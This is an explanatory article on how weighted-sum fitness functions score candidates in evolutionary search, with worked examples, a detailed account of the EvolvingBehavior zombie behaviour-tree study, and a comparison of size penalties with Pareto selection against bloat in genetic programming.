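# Fitness as a weighted sum of measures: how designers set the weights, and when the single score misleads

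## How a simulation run is turned into one fitness number

A fitness function is the rule an automated search uses to score its candidates. A candidate may be the behaviour of a game character, a driving policy or a small computer program. The search runs each candidate in a simulation, scores the run, and builds the next batch mostly by copying, recombining and randomly altering the high scorers. A search that repeats this over many generations is called an evolutionary algorithm. The designer may know what good behaviour looks like, but the search selects candidates only by their scores. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the performance metric it optimises.

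A run produces many measurements, but the search needs a single number to choose parents. Tournament selection, a common method, draws a few candidates at random and keeps the one with the best fitness. The experiments in *EvolvingBehavior* (Partlan, Soto and colleagues, 2022) draw four at a time. Whichever candidates are drawn, the algorithm must be able to pick the best. If one enemy in a game did more damage and another walked further, the algorithm can't pick a winner until somebody has decided how damage compares with walking. *An Overview of Evolutionary Algorithms in Multiobjective Optimization* (Fonseca and Fleming, 1995) argues that some conversion to one number is always necessary, because an evolutionary algorithm rewards a candidate with a number of offspring, which is a single quantity however many measures went into it.

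### From events to a sum

EvolvingBehavior is a tool for evolving the decision rules of game characters. During a run, the game reports events, such as a character hitting a player or giving up a chase. Each event updates a measure, which is a named quantity such as damage dealt. Counting during the run matters because the final state often no longer holds this information. For example, you can't tell from an enemy's final position how many chases it abandoned.

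An optional transformation may then bend the measure, for example by ignoring movement beyond some limit. Partlan and colleagues used piecewise linear functions, whose slope changes at chosen points. Finally the designer's weight multiplies each measure, and the tool adds the results:

F(x) = w₁·m₁(x) + w₂·m₂(x) + … + wₙ·mₙ(x)

Here x is the candidate, mᵢ(x) is the value of its i-th measure (after any transformation), and wᵢ is that measure's weight. A positive weight makes the measure a reward and a negative weight makes it a penalty. The tool uses this sum by default, but a designer can replace it.

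Other fields use the same construction under other names, which Knox and colleagues match up in a table. The main entries are these:

| Field | Score of a whole run | Score of one step |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness | no separate term |
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Utility theory | utility | no separate term |
| Motion planning and control theory | cost, with the sign reversed | cost, with the sign reversed |

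The match is close but not exact. Chance affects each run, so reinforcement learning tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all the runs a policy could produce. Fitness may be the mean of only a few actual runs.

Reinforcement learning gives a reward at every step, whereas an evolutionary search can wait until the end of the run to compute a score. This makes little difference for a weighted sum. If each step's reward is a weighted sum of what happened in that step, and later steps count as much as earlier ones, then adding up the rewards gives the same result as applying the weights to the totals for the run. Software for training simulated robots works this way. For example, the *Rewards* page of mjlab's documentation describes reward terms that each have a name, a function and a weight, and a "reward manager" that computes their weighted sum at every step.

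### Three enemies, three sets of weights

Suppose a designer wants an enemy that roams a map, attacks players, and does not keep abandoning chases. The table below shows the measures for three invented candidates at the end of their runs. The last three columns give their fitness under three sets of weights, with the weights in each set listed in the order damage, metres, abandoned chases.

| Enemy | Damage | Metres moved | Abandoned chases | (5, 0.5, −20) | (5, 0.1, −20) | (5, 0.1, −10) |
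|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100 | 2 | 210 | **170** | 190 |
| B | 0 | 600 | 0 | **300** | 60 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 150 | 8 | 215 | 155 | **235** |

Under the first set of weights, B wins without attacking anyone, because it walks a long way and avoids the penalty for abandoned chases by never starting one. Cutting the weight on metres from 0.5 to 0.1 puts A first, and then halving the penalty for abandoned chases puts C first. The enemies behaved identically in all three cases. None of the three sets of weights looks absurd, which is a large part of the difficulty.

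Transforming a measure can affect the score as much as changing its weight. If the designer keeps the first set of weights but counts movement only up to 200 metres, B drops from 300 to 100 and C wins by 215 to 210.

### What a weight means

Only the ratios between weights affect a ranking. Doubling the first set to (10, 1, −40) gives 420, 600 and 430, which leaves the order unchanged. A designer with three measures can therefore set one weight to any convenient positive value and has only two left to choose. Jakob and Blume (2014), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, require their weights to add up to one, which doesn't limit the possible rankings because it leaves the ratios free.

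The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between their measures. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a loss on another. In a weighted sum, the weights fix that amount, whatever the values of the measures. With weights of 5 for damage and 0.5 for distance, one point of damage is worth 10 metres of walking. Lowering the distance weight to 0.1 makes it worth 50 metres, which is why B falls behind A. A did 40 more damage than B, but the penalty for its two abandoned chases is equivalent to 8 points of damage, which leaves a lead of 32. B's extra 500 metres are worth 50 points of damage when the distance weight is 0.5, but only 10 when it is 0.1. A and B tie at a distance weight of 0.32 per metre.

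A bad weight is easier to catch when it is stated as an exchange rate. A game designer can more easily judge whether ten metres of walking should make up for one point of damage than whether movement should have weight 0.5. Converting every measure into money does not avoid the problem of setting weights because, as Jakob and Blume point out, the result is still a weighted sum, with prices as the weights.

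The right weight for a measure depends on its units. If the game logs distance in centimetres and the designer leaves the weight at 0.1, B's walk is worth 6,000 points and outweighs everything else. The weight would have to fall to 0.001 to restore the ranking. The example configuration in the mjlab documentation gives a weight of 1 to staying alive and −0.0001 to joint torques. The torque term is a sum of squared forces, in quite different units, so these weights don't make survival ten thousand times as important. By default, mjlab also multiplies every term by the length of a simulation step. Without this scaling, a run simulated at 200 steps a second would collect about four times the reward of the same run at 50.

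### Why the largest weight may matter least

People still tend to read weights as importance. In budget allocation, for example, experts set weights by dividing 100 tokens among the variables, giving more to those they consider more important. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) studied indices such as university league tables in *Ratings and rankings* and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the variables' actual influence on the index.

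This is because a measure can change a ranking only if candidates differ on it. Its effective weight is roughly its weight times how much it varies among the candidates. Across the three enemies, damage ranges over 60 points, which at a weight of 5 gives a swing of up to 300 in the score. Metres range over 500, which at a weight of 0.5 gives a swing of up to 250. Abandoned chases have the largest weight, 20, but the smallest swing, 160. In an early generation where no enemy manages to attack, the weight on damage would have no effect, however large it was.

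Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, with no correlation among them, then publications account for 78 per cent of the variance of the final score. (The paper puts the other two at 1.6 per cent each, which must be a slip: with uncorrelated variables the three shares have to add up to one, so each has 11 per cent.)

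A measure's effective weight also depends on how it correlates with the other measures. An exact definition of effective weight is the covariance between a weighted measure and the total score (how far the two rise and fall together), divided by the variance of the total. Paruolo and colleagues credit this definition to the psychometric work of Stanley and Wang. The shares always add up to one, but some can be negative. Under the first set of weights, the three enemies give about −2.8 for damage, 2.7 for movement and 1.1 for abandoned chases. Damage has a weight of plus 5, but the enemy that does none walks so far that, within this group, enemies that do more damage tend to score lower. When the weight on metres falls to 0.1, the effective weight of damage rises to 2.3, although its own weight is still 5.

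Designers usually put the measures on a common scale before weighting them. Min–max normalisation subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so that every measure runs from 0 to 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that every measure has the same variance. Both methods remove the units, but designers still have to use judgement. With min–max scaling, equal weights and few abandoned chases counted as good, the three enemies score 1.42 (A), 2.00 (B) and 1.10 (C), so B, the enemy that never attacks, wins again.

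If the range of each measure is taken from the current candidates, adding a new one can also change how the others rank. For example, a fourth enemy that walks 3,100 metres, does no damage and abandons eight chases scores only 1.00, but it widens the distance range so much that B drops to 1.17 and A ranks first. Designers can keep the exchange rates between measures stable by setting the bounds before the search begins.

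Standardising equalises the variances but does not change the correlations. If the dean standardises all three variables but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.66 for each of those two and 0.23 for publications. To correct for this, Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, propose multiplying the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix. In their simulated data, this kept two double-weighted indicators at exactly four times the variance contribution of the other three, while the ordinary weighted sum moved away from that ratio as the correlations became more uneven.

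This correction may be what the user of a company or country index wants, but it looks risky for a fitness function. If two measures have a correlation of 0.7 and intended weights of 1 and 2, the corrected weights are in the proportion −0.4 to 1.3, so a candidate would lose fitness by doing better on the first measure.

The same two effects occur in language-model training, which often adds up several rewards. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the highest variance can dominate a plain sum. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positively correlated rewards increase each other's influence even after normalisation.

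Decision analysis offers a more modest remedy. The UK government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends "swing weighting", which bases each criterion's weight on both its importance and the gap between the best and worst options on it. For the enemies, the designer would ask whether going from 0 to 60 damage is worth more than going from 100 to 600 metres, and set the weights from the answer.

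### Comparing candidates without weights

One candidate Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so comparing the two needs no exchange rate. An enemy with 30 damage, 90 metres and 3 abandoned chases is worse than A on all three measures, so A dominates it. A also scores higher under any weights with the right signs, because every term in its sum is larger.

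None of A, B and C dominates another. C does the most damage, B walks furthest and abandons no chases, and A abandons fewer chases than C and does more damage than B. The candidates that no other candidate dominates make up the Pareto front, so all three belong to it. The measures alone don't determine which of them is best, so the designer has to supply a preference. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) distinguishes methods by when the decision maker does this. With a weighted sum, the designer must state the preference before the search, without having seen what is achievable. Each of these three enemies wins under some set of weights, but that is not guaranteed in general, because some fronts contain compromises that no set of weights selects.

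A sum also allows a high score on one measure to offset failure on another. B did no damage, but its walking made up for that. The main alternatives to a sum treat such failures differently.

- **Product:** multiplying damage by metres gives B zero, and Jakob and Blume use a milder form in which penalty factors between 0 and 1 multiply an ordinary weighted sum.
- **Minimum:** each candidate's score is its worst measure, once all the measures are on a common scale.
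- **Hard constraint:** the search maximises one measure among candidates that meet a set limit on the others, so that with at most five abandoned chases allowed, A wins on damage.
- **Strict priority order:** the second measure counts only when candidates tie on the first, so that with damage first, C wins however many chases it drops.
- **Keeping the whole front:** the search returns all the undominated candidates, and a person picks one afterwards.

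A search that keeps the whole front still has to choose which candidates reproduce. Fonseca and Fleming rank each candidate by how many others dominate it, so A, B and C all have rank zero and an equal chance of reproducing.

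## Evolving zombie behaviour in a video game

Partlan and colleagues built EvolvingBehavior for game developers who work alone or in small teams and may have no specialist to program their non-player characters (characters controlled by software). Such developers usually want an enemy that acts in a particular way rather than the strongest possible enemy, and they specify that behaviour through the fitness function. To test the tool, Partlan and colleagues evolved zombies for a survival game. They also watched the zombies and played against them, so the study has both fitness scores and human judgements of the same behaviour.

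### Behaviour trees and genetic programming

A behaviour tree is a branching set of rules that a character runs through repeatedly to decide what to do. The design goes back to the Halo series of shooting games. EvolvingBehavior extends Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine with a built-in editor for behaviour trees. The leaves of the tree are tasks, such as moving to a location. Above them, a selector runs its branches in order and stops at the first one that succeeds, so earlier branches have priority. A sequence also runs its branches in order, but stops at the first one that fails. A decorator modifies a single node, for example by blocking it unless the character has noticed a player.

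One of the study's hand-made zombie trees shows how these parts fit together. The selector at the top first tries a branch that moves the zombie towards a player if it has sensed one. Otherwise, the selector runs a sequence that finds a waypoint, picks a patrol location and walks the zombie there. The zombie therefore wanders until it senses a player, then gives chase.

Genetic programming is evolutionary search over programs that have this kind of tree structure. To make a child, EvolvingBehavior copies one parent. It may then replace a random branch of the copy with a random branch from a second parent (crossover). It may also make a point mutation, which adds, deletes or replaces a node, or changes a value inside one. In the experiment, each child had about a 20 per cent chance of crossover and about the same chance of at least one point mutation. If those chances are independent, about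 64 per cent of children were exact copies of a parent, so a successful tree spread mostly unaltered and was scored again in each generation.

The search can only build trees from the nodes that the designer supplies. Partlan and colleagues provided 18 tasks and 12 decorators, plus the selector and the sequence. They included some poor nodes to see whether evolution would avoid them. One of these is a task that moves a character straight towards a target without finding a path around obstacles.

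### Keys, events and a sum the designer can replace

The tool has no fixed fitness function because the right one depends on the game. Partlan and colleagues give the example of a designer who wants an enemy to attack with no regard for its own safety. A search that rewards survival could work perfectly and still produce the wrong enemy. Designers therefore define fitness themselves. They name each measure with a key, such as "damage", and events in the game update that key's value for a particular character. They also set the weights, or replace the weighted sum with another rule.

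This arrangement lets a racing game and a zombie game use the same plugin with different keys. However, the designer has to write the code that recognises each event, and can make mistakes there before anybody chooses a weight. Damage is easy to recognise because the game already tracks it, but a chase has no obvious beginning or end. Partlan and colleagues counted a zombie as chasing if it kept heading roughly towards a player who was a short distance away. A zombie that happened to wander towards a player could presumably earn chase points too.

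Designers can measure the number of nodes in the tree in every game. Genetic programs tend to accumulate useless parts over many generations, called bloat, and a designer can't easily read or edit a bloated tree. A penalty on size is a simple remedy, although a Pareto search can treat size as a separate objective instead.

The size penalty may affect behaviour as well as readability. In *Towards Generating AI for Generative Worlds*, Partlan and Seif El-Nasr describe an early prototype in which some zombies attacked the player briefly, then turned and ran away. After they added the penalty, the trees became simpler over time and most zombies chased consistently. This is only a before-and-after observation, but a penalty on every node would plausibly remove branches that contributed little to the rest of the score.

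### What earned points

Lam, in *Procedural Content Generation*, a student paper about the tool, describes the measures in the zombie experiment as follows.

| Measure | Effect on fitness | What the game counted |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | reward | time spent moving |
| Chase start | reward | each new chase |
| Chase maintained | reward | time spent chasing |
| Damage | reward | harm done to humans |
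| Search | reward | time spent searching near a lost player's last known position |
| Failed movement | penalty | invalid or stuck moves |
| Chase reset | penalty | starting a new chase soon after the last one ended |
| Tree size | penalty | too many nodes |
| Tree size under six | penalty | fewer than six nodes |

Partlan and colleagues based the penalty for chase resets on earlier research, which found that designers deliberately stop characters from repeatedly chasing a player. They set the weights through preliminary experiments, a form of trial and error common among designers, and used the same fitness function in every condition of the main study.

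The measures were piecewise linear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a zombie scores one point a metre for the first 100 metres it walks and 0.2 points a metre after that. A zombie that walks 200 metres scores 120 points, only a fifth more than one that walks 100 metres. The total is still a weighted sum of the transformed measures, but it is not linear in the raw measurements.

The exchange rates now depend on what the zombie has already done. If each point of damage earns 5 points of fitness, it is worth 5 metres of walking to a zombie that has covered less than 100 metres, and 25 metres to one that has gone further. Variation between runs can also lower the average score. A zombie that walks 50 metres in one run and 150 in the next earns 50 and 110 points, an average of 80, while one that walks the same total distance as two runs of 100 metres averages 100.

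The two penalties on tree size show why a designer might want such a bend. If the only size term were a negative weight on the number of nodes, the empty tree would score best on size. Partlan and colleagues also wanted to discourage trivial trees, because evolution would take too long to build anything complex from them. With invented penalties of 10 points per node and a further 200 for having fewer than six, a five-node tree loses 250 points, a six-node tree loses 60 and a fifteen-node tree loses 150, an order that no single weight on the number of nodes could produce.

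### Choosing the parents

With tournaments of four zombies and a population of 50, about 95 per cent of the winners come from the top half. Larger tournaments would favour the best zombies more strongly, but the population would lose variety sooner.

Tournament selection depends only on the order of the scores, so it works even when they are negative. On the medium-sized map with six humans, the average fitness started at around −2,000, so giving each zombie a chance of reproducing in proportion to its score would have failed. But a lead of one point wins a tournament just as surely as a lead of a thousand, and each score came from a single short run, in which luck could easily account for a small lead.

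In every generation, the tool copies an elite unchanged and replaces the rest of the population. Partlan and colleagues set this elite at the top 12 per cent, or six zombies out of 50, so that random mutation would not destroy the best trees found so far.

### The experiment

The test game was Epic Survival Game, a sample project by Tom Looman in which a player tries to survive among zombies. Simple computer-controlled humans replaced the players. They wandered, avoided zombies and could sprint briefly when a chase began, so a zombie had to keep chasing to catch one. A human died after taking 100 points of damage and reappeared elsewhere two seconds later.

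Separate code detected the humans, chose the nearest one as the target and dealt damage whenever a zombie came close enough. The behaviour tree used that information mostly to control where the zombie went. To imitate a designer's unfinished draft, Partlan and colleagues removed the nodes for patrolling and chasing from the game's original zombie tree, which left the zombies unable to move.

The experiment had nine conditions, pairing each of three maps with 3, 6 or 12 humans. The population was 20 zombies on the small map, 50 on the medium map and 40 on the large one. All the zombies in a generation shared the map, so each one's score depended partly on what the others did. Each generation lasted 90 seconds of game time, which took six seconds at 15 times normal speed. A full run of 1,000 generations took two to three hours, and each condition had three runs. From each run, the researchers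 took the generation with the highest average fitness and kept its best tree.

They compared these 27 trees with hand-written trees and with trees from a random baseline. Three researchers, known as R1, R2 and R3, each wrote one tree to meet the goals in the fitness function. R1 had programmed game AI at a studio, while the other two had no significant experience with behaviour trees. The random baseline mutated and recombined trees in the same way but ignored fitness when choosing parents. It still used fitness to pick the final tree from each run, so the baseline trees were the best found in a long random search. This helps to explain why many of them could chase.

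For the final comparison, the researchers filled the map with copies of one tree, ran the game 100 times and averaged the scores. This removed much of the luck in picking a winner from a single 90-second run.

### The scores

The evolved trees had a median fitness of 434, compared with −598 for the random baseline. They were far ahead in six of the nine conditions, by 559 to 1,912 points, and the baseline did not outperform them in any condition.

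The statistical test nevertheless found no significant difference between the two. Partlan and colleagues first used a Friedman test, which ranks the five kinds of tree within each condition and checks whether some consistently rank higher, and found clear differences overall. They then compared the kinds in pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons. The average ranks in this table are reconstructed, and they reproduce the published Friedman statistic exactly.

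| Kind of tree | Average rank out of five | p-value against evolved | p-value against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, R2 | 1.3 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 |
| Hand-made, R3 | 2.3 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Hand-made, R1 | 2.7 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Evolved | 3.7 | – | 0.28 |
| Random baseline | 5.0 | 0.28 | – |

Partlan and colleagues attribute the p-value of 0.28 to low statistical power, and the ranks support this explanation. The random trees came last in all nine conditions, but the evolved trees usually came fourth, only one place ahead. The test treats a one-place gap of 5 points of fitness the same as one of 1,900. A simpler check also favours evolution. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that one of them would win all nine comparisons would be 1 in 256. That figure assumes the conditions were independent, but they shared maps, goals and a fitness function.

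R2's tree was the only hand-made one that the test distinguished from the evolved trees, but the comparison was not quite even. R2 had used a custom node that sent the zombie to a random nearby point. The researchers withheld this node from the evolutionary search because it would have made wandering trivial to discover.

On the medium map, the evolved trees sometimes scored higher than the human designers' trees. With six humans, the evolved trees averaged 521, compared with 397 for R2's tree and 262 for R3's. With three humans, they averaged 356, compared with 127 for R1's tree. Partlan and colleagues saw two possible explanations, and had to look at the zombies to find out which was right. Either some evolved zombies really were as good as the hand-made ones, or the fitness function was missing something the designers cared about.

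### What the observers saw

R1 and a fourth researcher, R4, watched the zombies at normal speed in three of the nine conditions, played against them and kept journals. R1 then read the trees to find out what caused the behaviour. R1 had written one of the hand-made trees, so was not a neutral judge.

On the medium map with three humans, the scores broadly matched the observers' judgements. Under all three evolved trees, the zombies wandered the map and switched to chasing when they noticed a human. The random zombies stood still until a human appeared. One evolved tree produced behaviour much like that of R3's tree. The other two used the poor movement node, and R1 could escape by getting the zombies stuck on obstacles.

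The large map with six humans was also among the six clear successes for evolution, but only two of its three evolved trees chased players. The third just patrolled, and R1 wrote, "The zombies totally ignore me". This failure was not visible in the average for the condition. Such a zombie resembles enemy B in the previous section's invented example, which won by walking a long way. Movement earned points by itself, and a wandering zombie could also hurt people by accident because the game dealt damage automatically at close range.

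R4 noticed a smaller oddity on the same map. Evolved zombies tended to lose track of a player who crouched, whereas random zombies stopped moving but kept attacking if the player was still close. This is probably because the evolved zombies had a patrol to return to, while the random ones had nothing else to do and so stayed where they could still cause damage.

Neither the evolved nor the random zombies patrolled on the small map with 12 humans. With so many targets nearby, a zombie could score well without searching for any. The random trees scored fairly close to the hand-made ones, and Partlan and colleagues think such small differences in fitness made it hard for evolution to select the better trees. Their fitness function rewarded movement, but patrolling added too little to the total here to matter. They suggest that a designer would adjust the function, or the number of humans, for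 each map.

The small map also had the smallest population, 20 zombies, which may have left evolution with too little variety. This explanation is hard to separate from the first because the experiment did not vary the population size on any one map. Evolution also showed no clear advantage in fitness on the small map with three humans or on the large map with twelve. The researchers suggest that in these two conditions the populations were too small or the search got stuck on a mediocre solution.

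### Why the best zombies did not search

Partlan and colleagues wanted a zombie that had lost its target to search the area where it last saw them. They rewarded this behaviour and supplied the nodes it needed, yet none of the most successful evolved trees produced it. One tree evolved on the medium map contained a node for finding a point near the last known enemy, but no movement node followed it in the sequence. On the crowded small map, one tree sometimes made the zombie move slowly around the place where it had last seen a player, but the zombie was using that position as its destination rather than patrolling.

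Evolution may have failed here because it never found the right combination of nodes, or because it had little to gain from finding it. R1's tree suggests the second explanation. Written by an experienced programmer, it was the only hand-made tree that searched for a lost player. Its zombies stayed nearby for five to ten seconds, changing direction often and pausing for a second each time. Yet its median fitness was lower than that of R2's tree and not clearly better than that of R3's, although neither of those searched.

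Partlan and colleagues conclude that they had not tuned the fitness function well enough to encourage searching. One tree is thin evidence, since R1's tree differed from the others in other ways too, but the explanation is plausible. Searching takes time that a zombie could spend earning points in other ways, so a positive weight on searching is not enough. Ten seconds of searching has to earn more than the zombie would typically earn by patrolling for those ten seconds and perhaps finding somebody else to chase. A designer who sees a positive number next to "search" can easily miss this, because the competing rewards are listed under other keys.

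The researchers built the tool themselves and still had trouble expressing their goals as a fitness function, so they think other designers probably will too. They had not tested this, since they played the part of the designers and already knew the tool's strengths and limits. The game was also simple, with no items to find and few ways for players to hamper a zombie. Partlan and colleagues have since released the tool as a free plugin, still in open beta at version 0.2.0, and invite designers to try many variations of a tree and pick their favourites. A designer who makes the final choice can reject a zombie that ignores players, provided that the search has produced a better one.

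### Later work on designers' goals

Some recent projects keep the original approach. *BGEN*, a student thesis project from late 2025, evolves behaviour trees in Unreal Engine 5 and scores them on damage, survival time and movement efficiency. Its development log records a check that agents received higher fitness when they survived longer and dealt damage. This is a useful test of the scoring code, but it can't show whether a player would want to fight the highest-scoring enemies.

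Partlan and colleagues had suggested quality-diversity algorithms, which look for many different kinds of good solution instead of a single best one. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) applies such a method to behaviour trees for two opposing armies. Fitness is the percentage of the other side's health that an army destroys, so there are no weights to set. The search itself produces variety by keeping strong armies that fight in different ways. A designer could browse these armies for behaviour that nobody had thought to reward. This doesn't help when the desired behaviour lowers fitness and the search has no category that would preserve it, which may have been true of the zombies' searching.

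A different approach is to postpone the choice of weights until after training. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained agents by reinforcement learning for two commercial games, the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West. In their main experiments the reward at each step has this form:

r = r_task + θ₁·r₁ + θ₂·r₂ + … + θₙ·rₙ

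The first term rewards the task itself, such as winning a fight, and never changes. Each of the others rewards a style, such as using a particular weapon, and is weighted by θ. The weights change from one training episode to the next, and the agent receives them as part of its input. One agent therefore learns to act under many settings, and a user can change the weights while the game is running. By contrast, an EvolvingBehavior designer who wanted zombies to search more would have to raise a weight and wait two or three hours for another run.

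The weighted sum also makes this training more efficient. An agent's action has the same consequences in the game whatever the weights are, so the software can recalculate the reward for a recorded step under other weights without playing the game again. Capobianco and colleagues did this for Horizon Forbidden West, using four extra sets of weights for every recorded step.

However, the agents can't handle every mixture of styles. The Horizon agent had 18 styles, many of them incompatible, and it performed poorly when the researchers set all the weights independently during training, so they mostly activated one style at a time. A style can also reduce performance on the main task, since saving tyres makes a car slower and fighting a strong enemy with a weak weapon loses more fights. The researchers leave that compromise to the user. Negative weights sometimes produced new behaviour. For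 example, when the researchers reversed the penalty for tyre wear, the car learned to drift through corners.

*AMOR* (2025) uses the same idea for simulated characters and robots that imitate recorded motions. It trains a single policy over a range of weights for terms such as joint angles, velocity and smoothness, and the designer tunes the weights afterwards. Both systems make a bad weight much easier to correct. They help less with a bad measure, because a user can only reweight the terms defined before training.

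A good game result also does not guarantee that players will see the behaviour a designer hoped for. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of agent. A behaviour-tree agent won 13.3 per cent of its games against human teams, while a plain reinforcement-learning agent won 1.1 per cent. Yet five participants chose the reinforcement-learning agent as the most human-like, and only one chose the behaviour tree. An agent that combined a language model with reinforcement learning came first on both measures, so the two qualities need not conflict. But using win rate as a stand-in for human-likeness would have put the other two agents in the wrong order.

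In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) use judgements of behaviour to guide the search for a reward function. Their system has no fitness metric, because they argue that one may be no easier to design than the reward function. A language model takes a description of the desired driving and writes several reward functions, each a weighted sum whose components and weights it chooses. The system trains an agent on each of the most promising functions. A second model, which can interpret video, then compares the agents in pairs using footage and driving data. A person watches the overall winner and comments in plain language, and the first model uses the comments to write the next batch of reward functions.

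Training can take days, so the system first filters new reward functions against the preferences it has already collected. A function that agrees with P out of N earlier comparisons gets an alignment score of (2P − N)/N. A function that agrees with 15 out of 20 scores 0.5, one that agrees with all of them scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores about 0. This tests a set of weights against judgements of actual driving before training begins.

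The method produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent with a reward function that experts had refined by hand. Ma and colleagues tested it with one car on one track, and one of them gave all the human feedback. The system also depends on the video model detecting what the designer cares about. In the zombie study, R1 had to play against the patrolling zombies to discover that they ignored players.

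## Searching for programs with a weighted score or with Pareto selection

The zombie study controlled tree size with a penalty in its weighted sum. The alternative is to treat size as a separate objective. Researchers have tried both approaches on the same problems, first in genetic programming and later in software engineering.

### Bloat and the size penalty

In *Reducing Bloat in GP with Multiple Objectives*, Bleuler, Bader and Zitzler give three possible reasons why evolved programs grow. First, useless code protects a program, because a crossover or mutation there does no damage. Second, there are many more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour, so the search is more likely to find a long one. Third, removing a large branch is more likely to break a program than removing a small one, so the children that survive tend to be those that lost little code. Growth uses up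 computing time and can stop progress altogether, since parents made mostly of useless code mostly exchange useless code.

In its simplest form, a size penalty is proportional to the number of nodes:

F = performance − c·size

The weight c sets how much performance each extra node must add to keep the score from falling. The table shows four invented programs and measures performance as the number of correct answers on 64 test cases. The stub is a single node that always gives the same answer, so it gets half of the cases right.

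| Program | Nodes | Correct | c = 0.005 | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | 1 | 32 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 31 | **30** |
| Partial | 11 | 40 | 39.9 | 38.9 | 29 | 18 |
| Compact | 25 | 62 | 61.9 | **59.5** | **37** | 12 |
| Bloated | 225 | 64 | **62.9** | 41.5 | −161 | −386 |

With c at 0.005, the bloated program wins, because its 200 extra nodes add two points to its score and the size penalty for them subtracts only one. With c at 2, the stub wins. The compact program wins for any c between 0.01 and 1.25, which looks like a comfortable range.

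However, the compact program does not exist when the search begins. The population may contain only stubs and partial programs, and a stub beats the partial program whenever c is above 0.8. With c set to 1, the compact program would win if the search found it, but selection keeps discarding the partial programs most likely to lead to it. Bleuler and colleagues cite experiments by Soule and Foster in which a constant penalty sometimes drove the whole population to the smallest possible size. This happened more often with higher penalties.

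Some rules postpone the size penalty. A two-stage rule ignores size until a program's error is acceptably low, then prefers the smaller of the acceptable programs. An adaptive rule raises c sharply once the best program in the population reaches the target. Both rules protect partial programs early on, but under the two-stage rule bloat continues until a program's error is acceptably low.

### Size as a second objective

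In 2001, three groups independently proposed treating performance and size as two objectives. The usual algorithm for this today is NSGA-II, the second version of the "non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm". Liu, Virgolin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, found it in about 70 per cent of the recent multi-objective genetic programming papers they surveyed. Each generation works as follows:

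1. The algorithm picks parents by tournament and produces a batch of children.
2. It pools the parents and children and finds every program that no other program in the pool dominates. These programs form the first front and have rank 1.
3. It sets the first front aside and repeats the test on the remaining programs to find the second front, and so on until every program has a rank.
4. Within each front, it gives each program a crowding distance, which is larger the further away the program's neighbours are. Programs at the ends of the front get an infinite distance.
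5. It fills the next generation with the first front, then the second, until it reaches a front that does not fit. From that front it takes the least crowded programs.

The next round of tournaments compares programs by rank and uses crowding distance to break ties.

Suppose a fifth program joins the four in the table, with 30 nodes and 40 correct answers. The partial and compact programs both dominate it, so it goes into the second front. None of the original four dominates another, so all of them have rank 1. This protects the partial program, which could not win under any value of c. If the next generation had only three places, the stub and the bloated program would take two of them as the ends of the front. The compact program would take the third, with a crowding distance of 1.71 against 1.04 for the partial one. (For each objective, the calculation takes the gap between a program's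 two neighbours and divides it by the range of the whole front, then adds the results.)

Bleuler and colleagues use a different scoring rule, adapted from the Strength Pareto Evolutionary Algorithm (SPEA). A program's strength is the number of programs that it equals or beats on both objectives, counting itself. Its score is the total strength of the programs that equal or beat it on both objectives, again counting itself. Lower scores are better. In the five-program example, the stub and the bloated program score 1, the partial and compact programs score 2, and the fifth program scores 5.

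This rule also penalises duplicates. If the population contains ten identical stubs, each one equals the other nine, so each has a strength of 10 and a score of 100. Under NSGA-II, all ten would still have rank 1, because identical programs do not dominate each other.

### Whether the population collapses onto tiny programs

A one-node program has the minimum size, so only a better one-node program can dominate it. Pareto selection therefore risks filling the population with tiny programs. De Jong, Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods*, kept only undominated programs, which made this risk extreme. They added diversity as a third objective, rewarding programs whose trees differed from the others in the population.

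De Jong and colleagues tested the method on parity problems, in which a program must work out whether the number of ones among its inputs is even. It solved the problems with three, four and five inputs more efficiently than basic genetic programming had in published results, and found what they believe to be the smallest possible solutions. According to Bleuler and colleagues, experiments with this algorithm showed that without some way of maintaining diversity, the population would converge on small trees that did not work.

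Bleuler and colleagues avoided the collapse without a third objective, because their scoring rule already favours variety. On an even-parity problem, their method found solutions faster than four single-objective approaches (a plain size limit, a constant penalty, the two-stage rule and the adaptive rule), and its programs were smaller. Bleuler and colleagues also tested whether the small, poor programs helped by serving as parts for larger ones, and found that they did not. Their remaining explanation is that keeping such programs makes the population more diverse.

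Badran and Rockett (2010), in *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*, questioned whether a special diversity mechanism was necessary. Reviewers had told them that multi-objective methods led to collapse, usually citing later work by de Jong and Pollack, but Badran and Rockett had not seen this in their own research. They noticed that de Jong and Pollack's first series of experiments, which collapsed, used only crossover. The second series added both mutation and a diversity mechanism, so either could have prevented the collapse.

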